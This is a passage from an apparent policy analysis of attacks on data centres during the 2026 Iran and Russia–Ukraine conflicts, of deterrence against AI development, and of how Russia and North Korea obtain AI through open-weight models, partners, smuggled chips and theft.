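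Amazon repeatedly lengthened its repair estimate. On the first day it estimated several hours, on the second at least a day, and on 30 April several months. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore anything customers had stored only in the first of the UAE zones.

The damage was worse in Bahrain, where AWS initially reported that a drone striking nearby had damaged one site. By September it had concluded that the damage covered several zones and that it could not restore anything held only in the Bahrain region, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Customers of MongoDB, a database company that runs on AWS, had already lost the use of their databases in Bahrain. They could neither move them to another region nor restore them from backups there, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

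From the second day, AWS urged customers to move their work to the United States, Europe or Asia. By September most had recovered and were operating from other regions, using backups or data they had still been able to copy.

The damage was also small compared with Amazon's business. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a record pace, and that Amazon planned to invest $220 billion that year, mostly in new infrastructure.

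### Why data centres are hard to defend

The Council on Foreign Relations attributes data centres' vulnerability to their size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. An average data centre covers about 100,000 square feet (9,300 square metres), and those used for frontier AI can be much larger. Data centres cannot be moved out of danger as bombers can; the United States, for example, moved B-1s out of Britain in October. They usually sit above ground in plain view, and replacing them takes a lot of money and labour.

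Because a data centre's systems depend on one another, an attacker can disrupt it without hitting the servers. In the UAE, the authorities cut the power to a whole building because of a fire, and the water used to put out fires did further damage. A defender has to stop nearly every drone, because one or two getting through may be enough.

Losing one data centre in the first UAE strike hardly interrupted Amazon's storage service. The failure of a second zone crippled the region, but customers with copies on another continent could keep working. An attacker would have to hit many sites in several countries to do lasting harm to a company that spreads its work widely.

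A large AI training site might be much harder to replace than the sites Iran hit, which Landymore (2026), in *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*, describes as non-AI data centres. An ordinary business can rent other servers within hours. An AI developer whose training site burned down could restart from a saved copy of the model, but it would need tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place, and these are scarce, so the strike might delay it by months. Nobody seems to have attacked a site where a company was training a frontier model, so the March strikes are weak evidence of how much damage that would do.

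### Iran's reasons

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, Haranas reports. The Iranian news agency Fars said the Bahrain strike was meant to find out what part such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. American forces use Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and run a version of Anthropic's Claude model on it, but they have not disclosed whether the strikes affected them.

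Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts much of the blame on Washington, which treated investment in these data centres as a test of loyalty and then gave them military uses. This agrees with Iran's explanation, although Iran, as a party to the war, has an obvious interest in describing commercial buildings as military ones.

Iran also threatened companies other than Amazon. In March the Revolutionary Guards declared the Middle Eastern sites of 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia, to be legitimate targets, according to *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

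Iran objected to what American forces were doing to it, and to the companies that helped them. It does not appear to have asked any of these companies to stop training AI models, or the United States to slow its AI programme. It would have objected in much the same way to a company that supplied the American military with fuel.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion group of AI data centres under construction near Abu Dhabi. It included a map of the site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the map was right. The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked.

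Stargate UAE will use one gigawatt of power and is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus, one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 leads the project, and its American partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. To get Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States.

The original plan was for a single campus of ten square miles (26 square kilometres), but in September Reuters reported that the UAE would probably spread the later phases over several sites around the country. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. They also wanted interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection against air attack. The Straits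 Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks* (2026) attributes the report to six anonymous sources and notes that Reuters could not tell how close the new plan was to being final. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

If the UAE does build underground, it will test Hendrycks and Khoja's view that data centres are too large and hot to bury easily. Splitting the campus into several smaller sites would make it harder to destroy, but the sites would need very fast connections to train a single model together, and Iran could attack those connections too.

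OpenAI may be reconsidering its role in the campus. Emirati and American officials had boasted that it would be the first tenant and would eventually take a fifth of the capacity. By mid-September it had not signed a lease, and the deal appeared to have stalled, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress with the UAE. The risk of another attack probably contributed to the delay, though there could be other causes.

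Insurance has also become more expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that businesses renting servers in the Gulf may now want a guarantee against further disruption, which no cloud company can reasonably give.

American companies have not abandoned the Gulf. Amazon says it is replacing its damaged equipment. In September Microsoft promised to spend over $10 billion on AI infrastructure in the Middle East by 2030, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times. In the same article, Andreas Krieg, a security researcher at King's College London, says he expects Iran's threats to change the cost and location of AI investments in the Gulf, but not to end the Gulf states' ambitions.

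Companies that avoid the Gulf may not find it easy to build in the United States. Landymore reports that in the November elections, American voters supported 40 of 41 local measures to restrict AI data centres. By making the Gulf riskier, Iran may have slowed the growth of American computing power a little. But Iran's drones cannot reach a data centre that moves from Abu Dhabi to Texas, so Iran loses some leverage with each company that leaves the Gulf.

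### The warnings of October and November

A ceasefire in April stopped the main fighting, but the United States kept up a naval blockade and attacks on ships continued. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, but the agreement collapsed within days. As later talks dragged on, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that Iran would attack the region's cables, data centres and AI facilities if heavy fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026).

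On 21 October a senior Revolutionary Guards officer said that Iran could target seven major internet cables under the Strait of Hormuz if anyone attacked its infrastructure. Two days later, two security officials told Reuters that Iran had drawn up detailed plans against undersea cables in the Gulf. One said that Iran would also try to prevent repairs, and that there would be "no more red lines" if the United States and Israel attacked again. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV presented the cables as a source of leverage in addition to the strait itself in *Iran will target fiber optic cables if attacked* (2026).

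The cables probably give Iran less leverage than the oil does. The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) cites an estimate by an analyst at the research firm TeleGeography that less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth passes through the strait. About 3% runs through the Red Sea, where Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen could help, but Tehran has not publicly threatened the cables there. Cutting the cables in the strait would mainly hurt banks, businesses and cloud services in the Gulf, and would make the region's new data centres less useful to customers abroad.

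On 30 November Rezaei made his most explicit threat against AI, telling CNN that if the United States resumed its attacks, "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers". He predicted an American economic crisis worse than that of 1929, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*. This is almost certainly an exaggeration, because the Gulf states have only a small share of the world's AI computing power. The first phase of Stargate UAE costs about as much as Amazon planned to invest every seven weeks in 2026. Frightened investors could lose far more than the buildings are worth, but another Great Depression seems unlikely.

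### What Iran was trying to get

Rezaei's threats depend on the United States attacking Iran, and Press TV's *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) gives the same condition. American companies could train whatever models they liked, even in Abu Dhabi, without triggering the threats if the United States did not attack Iran. Iran is threatening AI infrastructure to gain leverage in a dispute that is not about AI.

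Iran's threats are more credible than a threat aimed at stopping AI research would be. Iran has already shown that it will hit data centres, and the trigger, an attack on Iran, would be unmistakable. The demand is also modest, because the United States can meet it by not starting a new round of fighting, whereas halting AI research would mean giving up an industry. In the credibility model, a modest demand was much more likely to succeed than a demand to give up the whole programme.

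Iran also chose targets whose owners and hosts have influence in Washington. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a think tank, told Reuters that Tehran wants Gulf governments and company executives to press President Trump over the danger to their investments. One of the Iranian officials said Gulf states should blame Washington for any damage to the cables. They might, but they might also decide that Iran is a dangerous neighbour and ask for more American protection.

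It is too early to tell whether the threat works. The March strikes did not make the United States and Israel stop, and the war continued until April. By early December the United States had not resumed its full campaign. Global Times, citing Axios, reports that Trump said on 29 November there should be no new attack until Israel had formed a stable government, a reason unrelated to data centres. He also had to consider energy prices and voters who had just given his opponents control of Congress, so even a long peace would not prove that Iran's threats against AI had deterred him.

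American progress in AI seems to have continued despite the strikes. Iran hit ordinary cloud data centres, the first part of Stargate UAE had not yet opened, and American companies train their leading models mostly in the United States. The UAE and Bahrain suffered more, but neither leads in AI, and both had hoped to catch up by hosting American computers.

### Could a nuclear-armed state do the same?

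Iran was already under attack and had lost its supreme leader, so striking Amazon's data centres added little to the risks it faced. Russia and North Korea would lack this advantage in peacetime.

The targets were also close to Iran, in countries it was already bombarding, rather than in the United States. Russia could reach American-owned data centres in Europe just as easily, and North Korea could reach the memory plants around Seoul, but either attack would probably start a war with the United States and its allies. Both countries could try to limit the retaliation with nuclear threats, which Iran could not do. Those threats would be most useful after a war had begun, and would not make it much more believable that Moscow or Pyongyang would start one over AI.

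Iran put several data centres out of action for more than six months without needing nuclear weapons, advanced AI or a secret sabotage network. Any state with enough drones can threaten the data centres within their range. The United States could reduce that danger by keeping its most important AI sites at home, but its smaller allies cannot move theirs out of range of their neighbours.

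## Russia and Ukraine attack each other's data centres in 2026

Russia cannot move its data centres out of its neighbour's range either. Between 8 and 18 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck five of them, including the sites that house all three of Yandex's supercomputers. This time a nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI had to protect its own computers, and its thousands of warheads did not stop Ukraine, which has none, from attacking them.

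### Who struck first

Russia seems to have been the first to regularly target data centres in this war. NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) reports the Institute for the Study of War's finding that Russian forces had stepped up attacks on Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications since mid-September. The institute thought the Kremlin was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield.

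On 25 September Russian forces hit a Kyiv office building that housed a data centre of the internet provider Datagroup, which kept its services running from backup sites. The next day they hit another provider, Cosmonova, which had to shut down its data centre, and several television channels went off the air. Russia's Defence Ministry said that such centres "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". It then posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that the attacks disrupted internet access for 100,000 households. On 6 October the ministry said it had hit four more data centres in major Ukrainian cities, according to Sputnik's *Russia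 Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026).

Ukraine hit the first Yandex site two days later. *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives the dates of the five strikes.

| Date | Site | Owner | First reports of the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Fire; all operations stopped |
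| 9 October | Kaluga region | Yandex | Several modules out of action |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | Whole site offline |
| 14 October | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | Damage to a building under construction |
| 18 October | Near St Petersburg | VK, a social media company | VK said its services were normal |

There may have been more strikes. FederalPress, a Russian regional news agency, refers to mass attacks on data centres in October and November, but the best-documented ones were all in October.

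Each government says the other started the attacks. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Kyiv calls its strikes retaliation for Russian attacks on similar targets. On 15 October President Putin listed data centres among the sites both countries were attacking and said of the Ukrainians, "They started it. They shouldn't have started it." According to Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026), it was unclear whether he meant the Ukrainian strikes on Yandex and Sberbank or Russia's own strikes on Ukrainian data centres.

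The dates support Ukraine on data centres. But Putin was answering a question about Ukrainian attacks on Russian online retailers' warehouses. Those attacks had begun earlier, so he may have seen Russia's September strikes as a response to them. Ukraine could answer that Russia had been bombing its power grid for years. The same argument could arise over AI sabotage, because a state can usually point to some earlier harm to present its own attack as a response.

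### The damage

The Yandex strikes disrupted everyday life far more than the loss of a research laboratory would have. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that traffic on the company's network fell to about 70% of its normal level on the first day. The Associated Press reported trouble with banking, online shopping, maps and taxis, and some commercial courts reportedly postponed hearings. Yandex had held drills for losing one of its five or six large data centres, but it was not ready to lose three in four days.

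The facilities hit in October made up roughly 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The newspaper attributes the figure to an article it published on 12 October, before the attacks on Sberbank and VK, so it probably covers only the three Yandex sites. The drones destroyed less capacity than this, because part of the Kaluga site kept working.

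Most services had returned by 11 November. Repairing the buildings and equipment will take longer. The Moscow Times cites an estimate of up to six months from the business daily Kommersant, and the Associated Press found that most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years.

Yandex lost little of its customers' data. Ананьева (2026) reports in *«Яндекс» сообщил о потере 2,84% данных Yandex Cloud* that on 10 November the company announced it had restored access to 97.16% and permanently lost the remaining 2.84%. Only customers who had made no backups on the platform lost data, because it could not be recovered from the badly damaged equipment. Ананьева treats the percentage as a share of all customer data in Yandex's cloud, while The Moscow Times treats it as a share of the data affected by the strikes, which would make the loss smaller.

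It is less clear whether the Balakovo strike interrupted anything. Sberbank said all its systems were working normally, but monitoring sites recorded a sharp rise in complaints about its services in Moscow, St Petersburg and elsewhere, according to Meduza's *Users start reporting outages in Sberbank services after Ukrainian drone attack* (2026). The data centre was unfinished and probably handled few payments, so the complaints may have had another cause.

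### What Russian AI lost

Two of Yandex's three supercomputers were in Sasovo, and the third was at one of the other sites Ukraine hit. All three use Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip that Nvidia has since replaced with better ones, but they were still among the best supercomputers in Russia. The strongest of them ranks 101st in the world, while Sberbank's best, in Moscow, ranks 167th, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

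Neither company had said by 14 October whether the strikes had damaged any supercomputers, and both were still giving few details a week later. If a fire or the water used to fight it reached the chips, Yandex would have to replace them despite export bans, but if the buildings only lost power and cooling, the machines could run again after repairs. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the attacks "effectively" set Russia far behind in the AI race, but he could not have known how many chips had survived.

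Replacing the chips would be slow. Klimarev told Reuters that Russian buyers have to go through middlemen, pay high prices and find a seller who is not afraid of sanctions. Chinese chips would not be a simple substitute, because AI developers everywhere have built their software around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. In June Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive, called Nvidia's control of CUDA an even bigger problem than getting the chips.

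At Balakovo, Ukraine hit a data centre that Sberbank had not finished building. The bank had planned to complete it in the first three months of 2027 and put about 120,000 servers there, and it would be the bank's largest data centre in Russia, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Russian state media had reported that it would also hold the country's most powerful supercomputer. It is not known how long the attack will delay the project. Sberbank's best existing machine is in Moscow and was not hit, so the bank's GigaChat model has probably suffered less than Yandex's models.

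How much this matters depends on how far behind Russia already was. Before the strikes, Sberbank estimated that Russian models trailed the leaders by up to nine months, a far more flattering figure than the university's three to five years. Losing six months of work on one of the country's two main model families would be a serious setback if Sberbank is right, but would add little to an already very large gap if the university is. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set Russian AI back but have minimal effect on the global race, which seems correct on either estimate.

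Russia's use of Chinese open-weight models may suffer too, because Russian companies need servers to run them. Battlefield AI should be affected least, since a drone that carries its own chip can navigate without a data centre.

It is also uncertain whether Ukraine was aiming at AI. Reuters wrote that the attacks appeared to target Moscow's AI ambitions, and the choice of Sasovo and Balakovo fits that. But the same Yandex sites supported much of Russia's internet economy, and Ukraine had already been attacking refineries and warehouses, so damage to Russian AI may have been a secondary benefit.

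### Moscow's response

Putin did not comment publicly on the attacks on data centres until 15 October, when he said that Ukraine had started them. His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had said on 13 October that the government was discussing the attacks. On 14 October Putin held a meeting on information security that included the head of Sberbank. In the public part he asked for proposals to improve digital security and complained of "direct and hybrid aggression from abroad", but he did not mention the strikes, and the Kremlin denied that the meeting was about them.

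The government's practical measures were mostly defensive. The digital development ministry began talks with the military about protecting data centres, but Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia does not have enough air defences to cover such a large country. A decree that Putin signed in August, before the attacks, also lets the state take over the running of facilities whose owners protect them poorly.

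Putin later told the owners of non-state data centres to hold back 10% of their capacity for the government, which can demand it at 24 hours' notice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Putin demands Russian data centers supply capacity to the state*. This would help keep tax offices and courts online after another attack, but it doesn't add any computers. If owners leave that tenth idle, the order could take nearly as much capacity from private customers as the drones did, and AI developers would have to compete for the rest.

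Russia also kept attacking, hitting a data centre in Odesa and a bank's facility in Kyiv on 10 October, between the second and third Yandex strikes. On 2 December its Defence Ministry announced strikes on another data centre, logistics centres and a gas distribution hub, according to Lenta.ru's *Удары России по Украине 2 декабря* (2026). The next day the ministry said it had hit a data centre in the Kyiv region, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reports.

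### The nuclear doctrine and the drones

Neither Putin nor Peskov mentioned nuclear weapons in their reported comments on the attacks. No nuclear threat by another official over the data centres seems to have attracted notice, though Russian politicians have made so many during the war that one could have been missed.

The strikes did not clearly meet any of the doctrine's conditions for nuclear use. The loss of Yandex's servers did not critically threaten Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. A different condition would have applied if Russia's nuclear forces relied on Yandex or Sberbank to retaliate, but nothing public suggests that they do. The closest match is the condition about large numbers of drones crossing the border, which Russia could have invoked, but it could also have done so after many earlier raids on refineries and airfields.

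The Balakovo strike was the most dangerous in this respect, because the data centre is close to a nuclear power station and was meant to draw electricity from it. In 2024, Russia added attacks on hazardous sites that might cause an environmental disaster to the dangers listed in its doctrine, though such attacks are not among its conditions for nuclear use. Reuters found no reports of damage to the power station, but a drone that missed the data centre by a few kilometres might have caused a far worse crisis. AI companies elsewhere also want to build next to nuclear plants, so this risk is not limited to Russia.

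### Deterrence in a war already under way

Ukraine had little reason to hold back. Russia was already bombing its cities and data centres, so sparing Yandex would not have brought peace. Ukraine had also crossed many of Moscow's supposed red lines without provoking a nuclear attack, so it could reasonably judge that hitting a data centre in Sasovo would not provoke one either.

A government that is not already at war with Russia would risk starting a war with a nuclear power if it attacked Russian data centres. Russia's arsenal probably deters such attacks. No NATO country is known to have bombed a Russian data centre, although several could do so more effectively than Ukraine. The October strikes are therefore good evidence that nuclear weapons do not protect AI infrastructure from an enemy that is already fighting, but much weaker evidence about whether they protect it from other countries.

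The attacks are even weaker evidence about whether Russia could use a nuclear threat to stop someone else's AI programme. Russia does not appear to have warned Ukraine beforehand that it would answer an attack on data centres with nuclear weapons, so the attacks show that the general fear of attacking a nuclear state did not deter Ukraine, but they do not test a specific threat. The United States also differs from Ukraine. It is at peace with Russia, so it has more to lose from a nuclear crisis and might be easier to frighten. But it can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which gives it more reason to think that Russia is bluffing.

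The case does make it harder to believe a Russian threat of nuclear war over a rival's AI development. If Moscow did not threaten nuclear war when drones set fire to a data centre that housed two Russian supercomputers, a rival may doubt that it would start one over a training run in Texas. Moscow could reply that a rival's superintelligence would endanger Russia's survival, unlike the loss of Yandex's servers. The distinction is fair, but the rival would have to believe that Moscow saw the danger that way.

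### Retaliating against a state with few data centres

The Yandex strikes suggest that a state with little AI of its own has more to lose from an exchange of sabotage than its AI models, since the computers that train them may share a building with the ones that handle taxis and payments. Having few large sites increases the risk, because an attacker can disable much of the country's best computing in a week. Russia also made itself more vulnerable by requiring companies to store data inside the country. Ukraine had put copies of critical data on servers in allied countries, which limited the damage from Russia's attacks.

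But Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres in September despite the prospect of retaliation. Moscow may not have expected Ukraine to respond in this way; Putin admitted that Ukraine's attacks on warehouses had surprised him. Russian forces were still striking in December, though, after Ukraine had retaliated and Putin knew what it could do.

The credibility model gives some idea of when such retaliation might deter a state from attacking a leader's AI programme. In the earlier example with a 60% chance of domination, the laggard expected to lose 26.2 if it attacked and 36 if it waited. If retaliation against its data centres were certain, it would deter the laggard only by adding another 9.8 to its losses, about a sixth of what it would lose under domination. To the Kremlin, a few weeks of broken taxi apps and a delayed supercomputer are surely a much smaller loss than that.

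Minor sabotage is easier to deter. If cutting cables has a 1% chance of stopping the leader's programme and almost no chance of starting a nuclear war, it is worth only 0.36 to the laggard on the same scale. Losing a large data centre in return could easily outweigh that gain, provided the leader could tell who had cut the cables. So retaliation in kind should be least effective at deterring the attacks most likely to end the leader's advantage.

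A leader's threat to destroy a laggard's data centres also runs out quickly, because the laggard has few important ones. Ukraine hit half or more of Yandex's large sites in four days. A leader that wanted to keep making the threat would have to leave some of the laggard's data centres standing. The United States, by contrast, has so many that an enemy could destroy several and still threaten the rest.

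## Getting AI from partners or by theft instead of threatening its leaders

Russian businesses already do much of their AI work with Chinese models that anyone can download for free. Russia also has agreements with China and uses middlemen to find banned chips, while North Korea has hackers who steal money and workers who infiltrate foreign companies. These methods don't bring either country to the frontier of AI, but they provide much of what each could hope to gain by threatening a leader, with far less risk of war.

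### Models that anyone can download

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

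Other estimates of open models' lag are longer. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the longer lag is probably closer to what users would notice. Even ten months is much shorter than the three to five years by which Russia's own generative AI reportedly trails.

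Several Russian companies have built their models on Chinese ones. Yandex introduced a large model for its Alice AI assistant in October 2025. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's engineers started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and trained it further on several trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with an emphasis on Russian. T-Tech, which belongs to the same group as Russia's T-Bank, built *T-pro-it-1.0* on Qwen 2.5 and its successor on Qwen3-32B. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that another Russian model, MAX, is based on DeepSeek's code.

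*T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes how T-Tech adapted Qwen. The company replaced 34,000 rarely used entries in the model's vocabulary with Cyrillic ones, so that it would split Russian words into fewer pieces, and then trained it largely on answers from bigger Chinese models. On a test of Russian mathematics olympiad problems, T-pro 2.0 scored 54% and the original Qwen model 53%, while Sberbank's GigaChat 2 Max scored 14% and YandexGPT5-Pro 13%. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored only 11%, so a high score mainly reflects training in step-by-step reasoning. T-Tech made its model noticeably better at Russian conversation, but nearly all of the model's mathematical ability came from Chinese models.

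Russia can still train models itself. In November 2026 Yandex released a smaller one that it had trained from scratch, after about six months of work. In Yandex's own tests, the model scored higher on knowledge of Russia than a DeepSeek model over three times its size, but lower on English-language trivia. It uses an attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates words to each other) that Moonshot developed for Kimi. Sberbank says it built its model from scratch too, but Anton Frolov, who runs its generative AI development, told TNGlobal that Chinese companies had made open source "genuinely competitive".

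Demand for the Chinese models is growing quickly. On the cloud platform of MTS, a Russian telecommunications company, customers used Chinese models 11 times as much in the first half of 2026 as in the whole of 2025, according to Meduza. The models are cheap, and Russians can pay for them despite sanctions. Some customers also use an American model, GPT-OSS, because OpenAI has released its weights. It processed 7.5% of the text on Yandex's platform.

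Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A trillion-parameter model can fit on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the 9,000 processors that Sberbank reportedly obtained in three years were all H100s, they could hold about 560 copies, which might serve a large part of Russian business. North Korea can download the same model files, and a few smuggled servers would be enough to run them for its weapons designers and hackers.

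Open-weight models bring Russia closer to the leaders but give it no advantage over Ukraine or Poland, because everyone else can download them too. Russia may also benefit from them less than its officials hope. A Russian state academy predicted in 2025 that AI would raise productivity by 15–20% by 2030. Georgetown Security Studies Review calculates that this would require growth of about 3% a year from AI alone, while Russian productivity has grown by only about 1% a year over the last decade. Better models also would not fix Russia's low rate of AI adoption, which the same academy estimated was no higher than 10% in any sector of the economy.

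### What partners will share

In 2025 Putin ordered his government and Sberbank to work with China on AI research. *Limits to the No-Limits Partnership* (Hamilton and Stent, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Moscow State University set up a closed AI hub around Putin's daughter Katerina Tikhonova, who directs the university's AI institute. The hub plans joint laboratories with a Russian-Chinese university in Shenzhen, and one of its backers, the state-owned bank VTB, has begun using Chinese graphics processors.

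Hamilton and Stent doubt that this will amount to joint development. China is so far ahead that Russia will mostly be trying to acquire Chinese knowledge, while Chinese companies are likely to take the specific skills or intellectual property they want and then continue alone. China has also restricted exports of some advanced technology, including certain processors. Chinese laboratories seemed to have little interest in the Russian market in early 2025, according to The Moscow Times.

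Russia and China have reasons to distrust each other. A leaked counterintelligence document from the FSB, Russia's security service, calls China "the enemy" and warns that it is after Russian military technology. Hackers linked to the Chinese government have repeatedly broken into Russian defence and technology companies, although the two countries agreed in 2015 not to attack each other's networks. American intelligence accurately predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so Beijing may assume that any secret it shares with Moscow could reach Washington, as Georgetown Security Studies Review points out.

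Dependence on China also conflicts with Putin's insistence that without technological sovereignty "no other sovereignty is possible". Yet DeepSeek has become the most popular language model in Russia. Maxim Oreshkin, a senior economic official, has warned of "platform colonialism", and Hamilton and Stent think he had China in mind as well as the West. The AI Alliance, a Russian industry group, says its members have built their models from the start as a "sovereign stack", independent of foreign suppliers. But two of its members, Yandex and T-Tech's parent company, have built models on Qwen.

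The Kremlin puts up with this because it has no better supplier. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, Moscow is likely to tolerate more dependence if AI keeps improving quickly and less if progress stalls. Progress has been quick, so Russia will probably go on using Chinese models while complaining about them. Russia would then have trouble threatening China over AI, since China could respond by cutting off electronics Russia needs for its war.

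Russia has less to offer North Korea in AI. The treaty that Putin and Kim signed in June 2024 lists AI among the fields in which they will cooperate, and North Korea's main AI institute has sent students to Russia. But Russia has no frontier model to share, and North Korea can download Chinese ones without its help. Russia's experience of drone warfare is more useful. North Korean soldiers who fought Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region saw how both armies use drones, and Kim has since made AI-equipped drones a priority. Russia has received shells, missiles and troops in return. The drone experience helps North Korea on the battlefield, but the exchange brings neither country closer to the AI frontier.

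### Chips through third countries

China and Hong Kong are the main route for the chips that Russia still imports. Western governments keep a list of 50 types of goods that Russia's arms industry needs most. Hamilton and Stent put China's exports of these goods to Russia at nearly $18 billion since the invasion, including over $4 billion in 2025. They find that Chinese suppliers provide more than 85% of Russia's imports of these goods. The list covers everything from transistors to navigation instruments, so AI processors can account for only a small part of the total.

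Counts of AI chips are rare. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. A server of that type holds eight processors, so this one supplier could have delivered almost 8,900. That is about as many as Sberbank reportedly obtained in three years, so either the Sberbank figure is too low or much of the hardware went to other buyers.

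Companies can also rent computing power in another country. T-Tech ran its public demonstration of T-pro 2.0 on H100s, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to Russia. T-Tech may have smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

Russia's supply depends on how hard the United States presses the middlemen. Chinese exports of the listed goods fell steeply in early 2024, after the US Treasury threatened to sanction companies and banks that helped Russia's arms industry. Exports recovered, but Chinese banks still delay Russian payments for weeks or months. Russian buyers also have to outbid richer Chinese companies, both for smuggled chips and for chips made in China. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, mostly to China.

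These purchases can sustain a modest AI industry and supply the military. But to train a frontier model, Russia would need tens of thousands of the newest chips in one place, with enough electricity and air defence to keep them running, and a shipment of that many chips would be hard to hide.

### Stealing and copying

North Korea steals more money than any other government is known to. The research firm Chainalysis estimates that North Korean hackers took about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, most of it in one theft from the exchange Bybit that February. This is a lot of money for a poor country, but it is less than 1% of what Amazon planned to invest in 2026. Even if Kim spent it all on AI instead of missiles, he would still need a reliable supply of electricity and sellers willing to break sanctions.

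Thousands of North Koreans also work remotely for foreign companies under false identities. In June 2025 the Justice Department said they had found jobs at more than 100 American companies. One worker had gained access to restricted military data at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Two months later Anthropic reported that North Korean workers were using its Claude model to pass job interviews and do work they were not qualified for. North Korea already uses American AI to earn money, and its workers could steal secrets from an AI company that unknowingly hired them.

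The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer benefited China. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. There seems to be no public case of Russia or North Korea stealing the weights of a frontier model, though a victim might not notice such a theft or might not disclose it.

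A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the other's answers, which is called distillation. T-Tech did this with Qwen and DeepSeek models whose weights were public. Distilling a closed model usually breaks the owner's terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If that is true, Russian companies that build on DeepSeek or Kimi may be indirectly getting some of the abilities of American models.

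Copied and stolen models soon go out of date. Without the computing power to improve on them, Russia and North Korea would have to steal again every few months to keep up. Theft is also becoming harder to hide and may bring heavier penalties. Chinese officials have discussed making any theft or leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the country's national security law, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

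### The routes compared

| Route | Cost | Risk of war | What a state can gain | What stays out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight models | Servers and electricity | None | Models some months behind the public frontier | Unreleased models; any lead over rivals |
| Partners | Dependence on the partner | Almost none | Some chips, training and joint research | The partner's best chips and models |
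| Smuggled chips | High prices and unreliable supply | Very low | Thousands of processors a year | The hundreds of thousands that leaders buy |
| Theft and copying | Low for a state with skilled hackers | Low, but higher if it takes a leader's best model | Money, designs, perhaps a frontier model | The computing power to build the next one |
| Nuclear threats | Little money, but heavy diplomatic damage | High | A pause or a concession, if the leader believes the threat | Anything the leader will not hand over |

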